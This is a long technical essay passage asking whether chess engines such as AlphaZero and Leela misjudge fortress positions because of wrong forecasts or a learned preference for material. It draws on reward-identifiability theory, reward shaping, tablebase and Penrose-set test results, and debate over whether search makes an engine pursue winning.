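A similar gamble in chess would let White either play on from the fortress or end the game at once with a lottery that gives a win with probability q and otherwise a draw with level material. An engine that rated the fortress at 0.8 would switch at q = 0.8 whether it expected to win or valued the extra queen, so the gamble would only measure V again. Amin and Singh's result doesn't apply here because they assume that the agent acts optimally, which rules out the mistaken forecast.

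Replacing the fortress with a finished game would remove the forecast from the comparison. Suppose White can choose between a completed draw with 6 extra points and the same lottery. A player who cared only about winning would accept the lottery at any q above 0, while one with a k of 0.133 would accept it only at a q above 0.8. This test wouldn't work on standard AlphaZero, because its search scores finished games by the rules, without using the network.

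*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

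Every reward function can be part of such a pair. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Three other explanations show how little the policy rules out:

- The agent has a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that always produces π.
- The agent receives a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and it greedily takes the best-rewarded action.
- The agent has the negative of that reward and always takes the worst-rewarded action.

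Watching the agent in more environments doesn't eliminate these pairs. Preferring simple explanations doesn't either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so describing a strong chess player as someone who wants to lose and plans badly is about as simple as describing them as someone who wants to win and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones.

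AlphaZero is easier to study than a human because its programmers wrote its search, so an observer knows how it turns values into moves and can rule out the possibility that it chooses moves in order to lose. The value estimate v is still ambiguous, because a network learned it and it may contain a forecast, a preference or both.

An observer can also always explain a failure with a false belief. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls well short of the best possible success rate on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment under which the same behaviour is close to optimal. The paper also gives a minimum for how wrong at least one of the model's transition probabilities must be. AlphaZero has the exact rules, so its false belief would have to be about how the game will continue.

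*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a more encouraging result about agents that can pursue many different goals they are given. If an observer knows each goal and the agent succeeds often enough, the observer can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's policy. The model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer sequences of goals. A chess engine trained only to win doesn't have this range of goals.

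### Bets on an outcome one cares about

Decision theorists call a closely related problem state-dependent utility. They often infer people's beliefs from their bets, assuming that someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine thinks rain is more likely. The inference fails if money is worth more to the person in one outcome than in the other.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops an example from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the chances are even. If she died, he would enjoy money half as much. A bet paying 100 if she survives is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, while the same bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. A theorist who assumes that he values money equally whether she lives or dies will conclude that he puts her chance of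 survival at two in three.

In another version, Mr Smith would be so devastated by her death that money would mean nothing to him. He would see no point in betting that she will die, so he would appear certain that she will live. In both versions, his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions for rational preference, so we cannot tell from them that the inferred beliefs are wrong.

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. A person who assigns probabilities π(s) to the possible states and utilities u_s to outcomes in them will have the same preferences if we multiply each probability by any positive number a(s), rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by the same a(s). *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the same point for two states, where some utility function fits the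 person's choices whatever belief strictly between 0 and 1 an observer proposes.

In the fortress, the two states are a blockade that holds and one that breaks. One engine may assign a 20% chance to the blockade holding and a value of 0 to the resulting draw. Another may assign a 100% chance to the blockade holding but a value of 0.8 to a draw with an extra queen.

If either the forecast or the preference can be established independently, behaviour reveals the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers inferred what professional tennis servers believe about how their serves affect their chances of winning. They could do this because they could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win. Under the same assumption about a chess engine, a value of 0.8 with no chance of losing implies an 80% forecast of a win. But in the fortress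 case, whether that assumption holds is the question in dispute.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Another approach is to ask people directly what they believe. For a chess network, the closest equivalent is separate outputs for win, draw and loss.

### Material bonuses that leave optimal play unchanged

Even an explicit reward for material need not change how a perfect player plays. Researchers often add extra rewards during training to guide an agent, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. It relies on a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the new reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

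R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount on future rewards. In chess, take γ = 1 and let Φ(s) be k times the material lead. A player then earns k for each point it gains on the opponent and pays k for each point it loses. Over a whole game, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward G becomes

G′ = G + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

where s_0 is the first position and s_T the last. The player's decisions can't affect Φ(s_0), so any change in the best policy has to come from Φ(s_T).

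*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to set the potential to 0 in every final state. The chess player would then give back k for each point of its lead when the game ended, and its best moves would be the same as without the bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the best policy can change if the player keeps the bonus.

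Dvoretsky's position, where material starts level, illustrates the difference. Taking the queen leads to a draw with 6 extra points of material, while the slow plan leads to a win with 1. If k is 0.25, a player that keeps the bonus gets 1.5 for the capture and 1.25 for the plan, so it takes the queen. If it has to return the bonus, it gets 0 for the capture and 1 for the plan, so it declines the queen.

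A reward for captures is not enough to establish the goal reading, because two players could choose the same moves in every position even if only one of them received points for material. But some bonuses can change play. A player that earned points for capturing pieces but lost none when its own were captured would gain points from every even exchange of queens. Ng and colleagues show that, without more knowledge of the environment, extra rewards that can't be written as a difference in potential may lead to worse policies.

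These results assume perfect play. An engine that searches only a few moves ahead may count the bonus for taking a queen but not the later deduction that cancels it. AlphaZero's search has a similar limitation, because a material bonus in v disappears only in lines that reach the end of the game. In lines that stop earlier, the bonus can still affect the choice of move, as a forecasting error can.

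*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives almost the same formula for rewards that an observer can't tell apart. In its version, the bonus depends on the states an action is expected to lead to under the current transition probabilities. If the environment changes, two rewards that produced the same behaviour may no longer do so. The paper cites a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant. It also says that if the observer is wrong about the agent's beliefs, the inferred reward can be wrong even when the model fits the agent's behaviour perfectly.

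### Whether a "true internal goal" is a coherent notion

Some AI safety researchers prefer to define alignment by behaviour alone, because nobody can directly observe an agent's "true internal goal" and the notion may not even be coherent. In their view, a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour in future situations. This suggests there may be nothing left to discover about a chess engine once we know how it rates positions and which moves it plays.

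This position is convincing for differences that could never affect behaviour. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the same states, and it makes no sense to ask which set of numbers an agent really has.

A wrong forecast and a fixed material bonus are not equivalent in this way. Both give the same value for the queen-against-bishop fortress, but for two knights against a lone king, the wrong forecast gives 0 and the bonus gives 0.8. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar choice in CoinRun, where their agent might have learned to move right or to move towards the wall at the end of the level. Both explanations fitted the agent's original behaviour, and further experiments supported moving right.

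Researchers who define alignment by behaviour can accept such evidence and treat "goal" as shorthand for how an agent's behaviour changes across situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach. It examines which actions an agent might take in a changed environment when its past behaviour leaves its world model uncertain, without trying to describe every model that fits that behaviour.

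The behaviourist objection remains strong against a version of the goal reading that lets the material bonus vary freely between positions, because that version would fit any value the network could assign to a new position.

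## Tests on fortresses and solved endgames

Several research groups have tested engines on positions with known results. For fortresses, the result usually comes from human analysis, and for endings with few pieces it comes from a tablebase. These tests mostly count errors, which isn't enough to tell whether an engine made a wrong forecast or preferred material, but some individual positions are more revealing.

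### Evaluations that stop rising

Guid and Bratko had Rybka and Houdini, two leading programs of the time, search twelve fortresses from Dvoretsky's manual at every depth from 2 to 20 single moves. The researchers expected the evaluation of a won position to rise with depth, because a deeper search finds more of the possible progress. A fortress allows no progress, so its evaluation should level off.

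Both programs' evaluations levelled off in all twelve positions, apart from slight fluctuations in Houdini's. In one elementary fortress, Rybka gave its five best moves practically the same score from depth 9 onwards. The evaluations settled far from zero, so the programs still rated the stronger side as winning.

A flat evaluation doesn't prove that a position is a fortress. Rybka's score was also flat in the won ending of king and rook against king. Another position in Dvoretsky's manual looks like a fortress, and the scores of the most promising moves stay flat up to depth 20. But White can break through by sacrificing two of its last three pawns, starting with g3-g4. In its normal mode, Rybka did not recommend this move even at depth 30. When the researchers made it compute an exact score for every legal move, g3-g4 had the highest score from depth 17 onward.

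Rybka's code counted material explicitly, yet the engine gave up pawns once it searched deeply enough. A single winning sacrifice is therefore poor evidence that an engine's evaluation has no term for material.

The same flatness would be a forecasting error in a network that predicts results. If such a network gives White a value of 0.8 with no chance of losing, White should win about four in five such games, and the value should move towards 1 or 0 as each game is decided. It shouldn't stay at 0.8 through 40 moves of shuffling in game after game that ends in a draw. A fixed bonus for material would also produce a flat line, because the material doesn't change during the shuffling.

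### The Penrose set

Zahavy and colleagues assembled a larger test of 53 positions, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who had proposed one of them as a way to learn about the human brain. Two positions by Penrose and their variations make up 29 of the positions. Another 18 are blocked positions that the team composed, and the last six are mostly fortresses from earlier collections. According to the listed solutions, 46 positions are draws, five are wins for the player to move and two are losses.

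The set includes Dvoretsky's position both before and after the capture of the queen. The position comes from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai, who was losing, offered his queen as a last chance, and Petrosian took it. Petrosian presumably wanted to win, so an engine that makes the same capture may simply have made the same misjudgement.

The researchers counted a position as solved if the engine's value after a search was within a set margin of the correct value, on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. They used margins of 0.25 and 0.1. On AlphaZero's usual scale from −1 to 1, an engine solves a drawn position under the wider margin if its value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

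The table gives the percentage of positions solved. AlphaZero ran 1 million simulations per position for the shorter time and 100 million for the longer one. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses.

| Engine | 2 minutes per move | 20 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |

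A program that called every position a draw would score 87%, far more than any of these engines. Most of the engines' errors are therefore draws that they evaluate as wins. But a high score on this set wouldn't prove that an engine can recognize fortresses, because an engine that tended to predict draws in general would also score well.

The pass mark could also hide a preference for material. Suppose a network correctly predicts a draw and then adds a bonus of k for each point of its material lead. With a 6-point lead, it would still pass at the wider margin if k were below about 0.083. Many positions in the set have much larger leads, which would reveal a smaller bonus, but they would also reveal a small error in a forecast based on material.

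The AlphaZero version that failed almost completely, described earlier, had a shorter training run and scored 3.6% with a million simulations. The fully trained version in the table scored 40.9% with the same amount of search. Neither had trained on the test positions, so more training on ordinary chess was enough to correct many of the errors. The obvious explanation is that the network's forecasts improved, but any bonus it gave for material might also have shrunk, because training penalizes such a bonus whenever it makes the predictions worse.

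### Fortresses with added or missing pieces

In Penrose's best-known position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and pawns. All three bishops move on dark squares. White controls the light squares, and neither side can make progress. Zahavy and colleagues varied Black's pieces and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, evaluated each position. All the positions in this table are draws.

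| Black's pieces, besides king and original pawns | Black's lead in points | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three more pawns | 26 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four more pawns | 27 | Wrong |
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Correct |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Wrong |

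Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines may misjudge positions when the material advantage passes some threshold. The results don't fit a single threshold in points, because Stockfish was right with a lead of 23 and wrong with a lead of 22. It also gave different verdicts on two positions with the same lead of 26, which a fixed bonus per point would treat alike. Adding a second bishop led to an error in both families of positions, perhaps because a free bishop gives the search many more harmless moves. These are brief remarks about one engine, so they can only suggest explanations.

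Removing a piece can also change the correct result. In the other Penrose position, Black has three bishops and a knight against White's king and pawns, and the game is a draw. Without the bishop on e6, White wins by moving the king across the board to capture two pawns. Without the bishop on c8, Black's king can escape from the corner and Black wins. Black has lost 3 points of material in both cases, so no formula based only on material can get both positions right.

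The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson used this kind of alteration in a 2021 study of Leela, which Zahavy and colleagues summarize. He collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and ran several Leela networks on the results. Even the best network failed to solve all of them after a million simulations. Often the search had not explored the right move enough. In other cases Leela found the right move but still misjudged the position.

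Someone who only watched Leela's moves could not see that second kind of failure. Steingrimsson concluded that Leela struggles to generalize to such puzzles. He got better results by increasing exploration, and by considering several of the engine's top moves and guiding it through the stages of a position. These remedies improve the engine's forecast without changing the value it assigns to winning, which fits the view that the forecast was wrong. They don't rule out a bonus for material, though, because a longer search can also find exact results that override such a bonus.

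Some of the test positions are so strange that errors on them may reveal little about ordinary play. One composed position in the Penrose set gives White 13 bishops and five pawns. No legal game could produce it, because with five pawns left, White could have promoted at most three. A network has to extrapolate far beyond its experience to rate this position, whatever it learned about material in real games.

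### Leela and Stockfish against tablebases

Tablebases allow much larger tests and leave no doubt about the correct result. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, counting the kings. It included only positions where the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela did not have to find the fastest win.

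An early network, trained for only 60 updates, made mistakes in about 10% of these positions when it played its policy's top move without search. A strong network from 2021 made mistakes in 0.23%. In a master's thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) extended the test to a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives the strong network's error rates.

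| Simulations per move | Four pieces | Five pieces, won positions | Five pieces, drawn positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| 400 | 0.0034% | 0.040% | 0.297% |
| 800 | 0.0012% | 0.025% | 0.17% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.011% | 0.105% |

These low rates don't show that Leela judges drawn positions correctly. In a drawn position, only a losing move counted as a mistake. An engine that rated a drawn position with a useless extra rook at 0.9 and shuffled its pieces safely would have made no mistakes by this measure. The most relevant captures here turn a win into a draw, as in Dvoretsky's position, but the studies don't report how many of Leela's mistakes were of this kind.

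Haque also examined value estimates in a few positions where Leela made mistakes. In one, White has a pawn one step from promotion against a rook, so White is 4 points behind in material. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The network rated the position after the drawing move at 0.91 and the positions after the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. When using search, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a winning move.

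A fixed bonus for material can't explain the 0.91, because it would have lowered White's value. A forecaster could easily make this error if it had learned that such pawns usually promote and win. Someone who favours the goal reading could reply that the bonus included the queen the network predicted, but then the bonus would depend on a mistaken prediction.

Two of Haque's other examples have level material. With a queen on each side, the network rated a winning king move at 0.27 and a drawing one at 0.28. With one pawn on each side, it rated both a winning and a drawing move between 0.10 and 0.15. In both positions the network failed to distinguish a win from a draw, and neither player had extra material for it to favour. Haque chose the examples because they were interesting, so they don't show what share of Leela's errors are unrelated to material. He leaves a systematic study of the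 value estimates to future work.

Haque sorted positions by what the thesis calls decision depth, which is the number of single moves to checkmate in a won position, or the length of the longest loss that a wrong move could allow in a drawn one. The bare network made mistakes more often at depths with few positions in the tablebase, even when the win was short. This suggests that the network plays badly where it has had little practice. But Haque counted positions in the tablebase, and the positions in Leela's training games may be distributed differently.

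Search usually corrected the network's choice, but not always. In one position with queen and rook against queen, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw, and returned to a winning move only after about 80,000. The policy's initial choice was correct, but the search went wrong because it averaged misleading values from later positions.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines on endings with three to five pieces. When both engines used only their networks, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. In the four endings where the researchers also tested a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850,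 well below Stockfish's full strength, so the comparison doesn't establish which engine plays endings better at its best.

Both engines erred most often in drawn positions with queen against rook, Stockfish in 9.6% of them and Leela in 4.6%. Neither engine made any mistakes with king and bishop against king. Every such position is a draw whatever the players do, so a network that gave the bishop a value of 0.4 would also have made no mistakes.

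Sadmine and colleagues also examined won positions from eight endings in which Black has only a king and a pawn. In all eight, White was attacking the pawn in a smaller share of the positions Leela misplayed than of those it played correctly. With queen and rook against a pawn, for example, the shares were 51% and 58%. Captures evidently gave Leela no special trouble. However, capturing the last pawn is usually the right move, so a player that wanted material and one that wanted to win would mostly choose the same moves.

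A similar test in Go suggests that a network may overrate captures. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues tested KataGo, a strong program of the AlphaZero type, on endgames that another program could solve exactly. KataGo played White in 120 positions that White should win by half a point. Searching 100 positions per move, it lost 11 of the games. In one simple example, its policy wrongly favoured a capture, and the researchers report that it favours capturing moves too much in general. However, this bias may have been learned from earlier games and does not necessarily mean that the program places a high value on captured stones.

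### Perfect play and practical results

Because a network learns from games between fallible players, it can disagree with a tablebase without having made a bad forecast.

Haque's error rates show how far practical results can be from perfect play. Suppose a defender with a queen against a queen and rook has to make 50 moves, each of which could lose the game, and that the attacker never errs. If the defender makes a mistake 0.17% of the time, the rate for Leela with 800 simulations, it holds the draw with probability

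(1 − 0.0017)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The correct forecast for the attacker is then about 0.08. A defender that plays without search and errs 5.19% of the time survives with probability 0.07, so the correct forecast for the attacker is 0.93. The tablebase gives 0 in both cases. A high value in a drawn position can therefore be accurate for weak enough players. The calculation is only illustrative, because real errors cluster in difficult positions.

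The reverse happens when a win is hard to find. The longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 single moves. If a network rates such a position below 1, the rating may reflect the chance that the attacker will fail to win.

Fortresses are useful partly because many leave little room for this excuse. In one blocked position from the Penrose set, Black only has to keep moving the king between f8 and e7. Almost any player could do that forever, so the practical result is the same as under perfect play, and a high value for White is wrong by either standard. Before a fortress is complete, however, the defender may need to find precise moves. Black had to find several after the capture of the queen in Dvoretsky's position.

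Researchers could settle doubtful cases by having an engine play many games against itself from the position, using the same search as in training. If nearly all the games end in draws but the network still gives the attacker 0.8, mistakes by the defender don't explain the estimate.

### Fortresses and trapped pieces that Leela recognized

Some of Leela's networks evaluate difficult positions far better than these scores might suggest. In the tournament fortress described earlier, Monroe and Chalmers's network predicted a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. Stockfish evaluated the position at 7, a near-certain win for the attacker, since Monroe and Chalmers equate even a 3 with a winning probability above 99%.

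If the correct value is 0, any forecasting error and any bonus for material together add up to only 0.19 in the attacker's favour here. Part of that might not be an error, since a fallible defender could still lose.

Another position from a game between the two engines separates material from winning chances more directly. Leela, playing Black, trapped White's rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. The network gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning, 54.1% of drawing and 5.6% of losing. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn from b2, which freed the rook but put Black a point further ahead in material. Black's estimated chance of winning fell to 17.1%, and the chance of a draw rose to 77.7%. The probability of the pawn move fell from 37% to less than 5%.

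On AlphaZero's scale, Black's value dropped from 0.35 to 0.12 when Black gained a pawn. The network took account of whether the rook could move, so it does more than count pieces. But it could still have a preference for material. With a bonus of 0.133 per point of material, the forecast itself would have fallen by 0.36, and the extra pawn would have offset 0.13 of that fall. Ruling this out would require knowing Black's true chances in both positions.

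Leela has also built a fortress by giving up its queen. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game from April 2025, played in a match that Stockfish won overall. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position in this game as an almost certain win. Leela sacrificed its queen on move 47 to close off every route into Black's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and then tried a rook sacrifice, but the fortress held.

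A post on the forum LessWrong, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, makes the opposite claim about Leela. It presents a locked position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. Stockfish rates White as winning until the draw under the 50-move rule is close enough for its search to reach. According to the post, Leela does no better on such positions, but this is hard to check because the post gives no Leela version, evaluation or success rate.

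Both accounts may be right, because they concern different kinds of position. Leela's successes come from tournament games, and its training games probably contained similar structures. The post's position is an artificial blockade, like many in the Penrose set, on which AlphaZero scored lower than Stockfish 15. A network trained on results should be most reliable in positions like those it has seen. The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. Monroe and Chalmers and the chess columnist picked games that showed Leela at its best, and nobody in these sources tested both engines on matched sets of natural and artificial fortresses.

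Both engines have changed since most of these tests. Stockfish's developers report that version 18, which evaluates fortresses better, gained up to 46 points over version 17 in Elo, a rating based on game results. They report that version 19 gained up to 44 more.

These gains don't indicate how many fortresses the new versions would solve, because ratings come from whole games, in which fortresses are rare. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, every change to Stockfish must pass a series of self-play games, and fortress detection historically added too little strength to justify the extra code. Selecting changes by game results therefore gives developers little incentive to deal with fortresses, just as training a network on those results does little to improve how it handles them.

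The solve rates on the Penrose set date from 2023, and the tablebase studies used versions of Leela from 2021 to 2023, so neither gives a reliable error rate for the engines of late 2026. Leela's and Stockfish's errors may also have become more alike, because Stockfish's network now trains on positions scored by a Leela network. When Leela overrates a fortress, the same mistake can enter Stockfish's training data.

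## What more search and further training change

Test scores measure how often an engine errs, but researchers can learn more by changing the engine and checking which errors disappear. A longer search adds information about later positions without changing the network, while further training changes the network.

### Raw and searched values on two Penrose positions

Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero in two configurations, a full one that took about a week and a fast one that took less than a day. The fast one produced the engine that failed almost the whole Penrose set. For two of Penrose's positions, they published that engine's raw values and its values after search.

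In the position where Black is 12 points ahead, with three extra bishops and an extra knight, it is White's turn and the only legal moves are king to b1 or b2, both of which draw. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the network's raw value estimate was a win for White after either move. The search correctly lowered the estimate to a draw.

The other is Penrose's best-known position, where Black leads by 29 points. White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring light square. Every other move loses, including two pawn moves that capture a rook. The raw value again predicted a win, and a search of a million simulations changed this to a loss, which is also wrong.

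If the network predicted that White would win, it wasn't overrating material, because White has only a king and pawns. A bonus for material or a learned rule that the side with more pieces usually wins would have lowered White's value.

However, the raw values may mean the opposite. AlphaZero's value is the expected result for the player to move. To rate a move by White, the network evaluates the position after that move, when it is Black's turn, so a value near 1 means Black is winning. Anyone plotting White's chances has to reverse the sign. Zahavy and colleagues don't say which player's viewpoint their plot uses. If they left the sign unchanged, the network rated Black as winning in both positions and did overrate material.

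Another example from Zahavy and colleagues suggests that the signs of the raw values were reversed. In a puzzle where the only correct move draws, the raw values showed a draw for that move and a win for the others. The other moves must lose, or the solution wouldn't be unique, so with the signs reversed the network was right about every move. But Zahavy and colleagues also say that a retrained network's raw values in Penrose's position showed a loss for the losing moves, which is correct only from White's viewpoint. Until someone checks the sign, these raw values are poor evidence for whether the error was a wrong forecast or a wrong goal.

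The searched value is clearer because the search stores each move's value from the viewpoint of the player choosing it. In Penrose's position, the searched value wrongly favoured Black, which had far more material.

The policy gave all of White's moves in that position about the same probability, so it didn't favour capturing a rook. It may have learned nothing useful about such a strange position.

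### How a search corrects a fortress

Suppose that a fraction f of the simulations from a fortress end in a draw under the rules, and that the rest end in unfinished positions with an average estimate of v̄. The searched value is then

Q = (1 − f) · v̄

If v̄ is 0.8, f must be above 0.375 for Q to fall below 0.5, the wider pass mark for a drawn position in the Penrose set. In a search of a million simulations, more than 375,000 would have to reach a finished draw.

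This holds whether the 0.8 comes from a bad forecast or from a bonus for material. But the two causes could have different effects in the unfinished positions. A network that forecasts correctly but adds a fixed bonus per point of material overvalues every position in the fortress by the same amount, as long as the material stays the same. Q then falls exactly in proportion to 1 − f. A faster fall would mean that the network had rated some later positions more accurately than the starting one, which a fixed bonus can't explain. Researchers could test this by recording how each simulation ended, but Zahavy and colleagues report only the final values.

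### A hundred times more search

With the full configuration, Zahavy and colleagues increased the search from 1 million to 100 million simulations per position, the most that fitted in memory. The table shows how many puzzles AlphaZero solved in four of their sets.

| Puzzle set | 1 million simulations | 100 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose set | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Challenge set (multi-step puzzles that trick engines) | 28.9% | 30.0% |
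| Hard Talkchess | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Lichess (hard puzzles from online games) | 85.5% | 93.7% |

The extra search doubled the score on Hard Talkchess but solved only about two more positions in the Penrose set. It also helped little on the Challenge set, where several puzzles require the player to build a fortress.

More search helps less with fortresses because a hundredfold increase doesn't make the search much deeper. If the search concentrated on three moves in each position, it would reach only about four single moves further ahead. That may be enough to find a hidden checkmate, but the 50-move rule takes 100 single moves to produce a draw. A game also ends in a draw when a position occurs three times, which can happen much sooner, but a side with many spare pieces can avoid repetition by continually moving them to new squares.

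More ordinary training made a much bigger difference than more search. With a million simulations, the full configuration scored 37 percentage points higher than the fast one, while a hundred times more search added about 4 points. Most of the errors that AlphaZero could correct were therefore in its network.

Errors can survive a search even when they don't involve material. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which researchers can check moves against perfect play. Neither game has captures, and in Chomp both players always have the same moves available, so neither player can be ahead in material. Kong and colleagues found that AlphaZero played both games strongly but not perfectly, even with search.

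### Whether search makes the engine pursue winning

Alignment researchers disagree about what this kind of engine is optimizing. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually create systems that try to maximize reward. On this view, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a March 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that AlphaGo-style programs contain a tree search that does maximize reward directly. The learned parts guide the search and are trained on its results. Turner replied that a system counts as "reward-driven" only if most of its optimization comes from the search and not from the evaluation of positions where the search stops. Turner said AlphaZero fails this test because it was still extremely good without its search.

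If move choice depends mostly on the learned evaluator, the whole engine might favor moves that achieve something merely correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces.

The opposing view is that the network is only a cache of earlier search results, which saves time. As the search grows, it replaces these estimates with the actual results of finished games. If an engine overrated captures, a larger search would show that a particular capture doesn't help it win, and the engine would stop choosing it. On this view, the engine as a whole aims at winning even if the network makes mistakes.

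Search contributes a great deal to AlphaZero's strength. Zahavy and colleagues say that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it follows its policy without searching. At that difference, the weaker player's expected score is about 0.3%. But this comparison reflects the search and the evaluator together, not just the effect of searching for real wins, because most simulations in the middle of a game end in a position that the network has to evaluate.

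The claim that search converges on the true result also needs qualification. Much of the theory concerns UCT, a simpler relative of AlphaZero's search. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains that the original 2006 argument for UCT's convergence relied on an independence assumption that doesn't hold. The paper proves a weaker guarantee.

Even when a search converges, it may do so slowly. In *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, Chang (2024) discusses a modified UCT whose expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. At that rate, running a hundred times as many simulations reduces the expected error by a factor of ten. Chang adds that UCT's time and memory requirements can depend on the total number of possible states, which for chess is far too large for any computer to handle.

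The worst cases are much slower. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree D moves deep on which UCT takes an extraordinarily long time to find the best result. The algorithm explores too little and can neglect good branches that looked bad at first. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) corrects an oversight in their proof and extends the result to AlphaZero's search. On such a tree, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best move can grow roughly as

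2^(2^(D − O(log D)))

where O(log D) is a correction that grows much more slowly than D. If the inner exponent is 5, the result is about 4 billion. If it is 7, the result is about 3 × 10³⁸.

Real chess positions needn't be this bad, but a search may neglect the quiet winning plan in Dvoretsky's position for a long time.

The cache view is right about an AlphaZero with unlimited search, because a complete search would use only the exact scores of finished games. Turner's view better fits a real engine in a fortress, where almost all the values come from the network. Ngo and colleagues warn that better predictions can make a planner worse if its goal is biased, and this could apply there too, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

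The cache view also depends on the search having exact results to converge on. MuZero's search has none, so a longer search wouldn't necessarily correct a bias in its learned values.

However, the dispute doesn't settle whether a network's value is a forecast or a preference. Either kind of error can determine the move unless search is unlimited. The comparison with a cache is also misleading in unfamiliar positions, because a cache returns answers that a program has already worked out, while a network extrapolates from positions that aren't similar.

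### Training on the puzzles themselves

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero could learn to judge the puzzles. They started half of its training games from the normal opening position and half each from a puzzle chosen at random from the Penrose and Challenge sets. AlphaZero received no solutions and learned from the results of its own games as usual.

The table gives its scores on the Penrose set. They all come from the fast configuration with a million simulations, so they aren't comparable with the full version's 45.3%.

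| Extra starting positions in training | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole set | 3.64% |
| All Penrose and Challenge puzzles | The whole set | 96.23% |
| The same, with varied move counters and more exploration | The whole set | 100% |
| 36 random positions from the set | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| The 36 positions outside the best-known Penrose family | The 17 in that family | 11.76% |

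The improvement from 3.64% to 96.23% shows that this type of network can represent the right answers and learn them from game results. The retrained network's raw values were also correct in both Penrose positions described above, so it no longer needed the search to correct them.

But AlphaZero was tested on the same positions it had practised from. Half of its games started from one of about 70 puzzles, so each puzzle was the starting point of roughly 0.7% of all games. That is far more practice than any particular fortress would get in ordinary self-play, and the network may have memorized some of the results.

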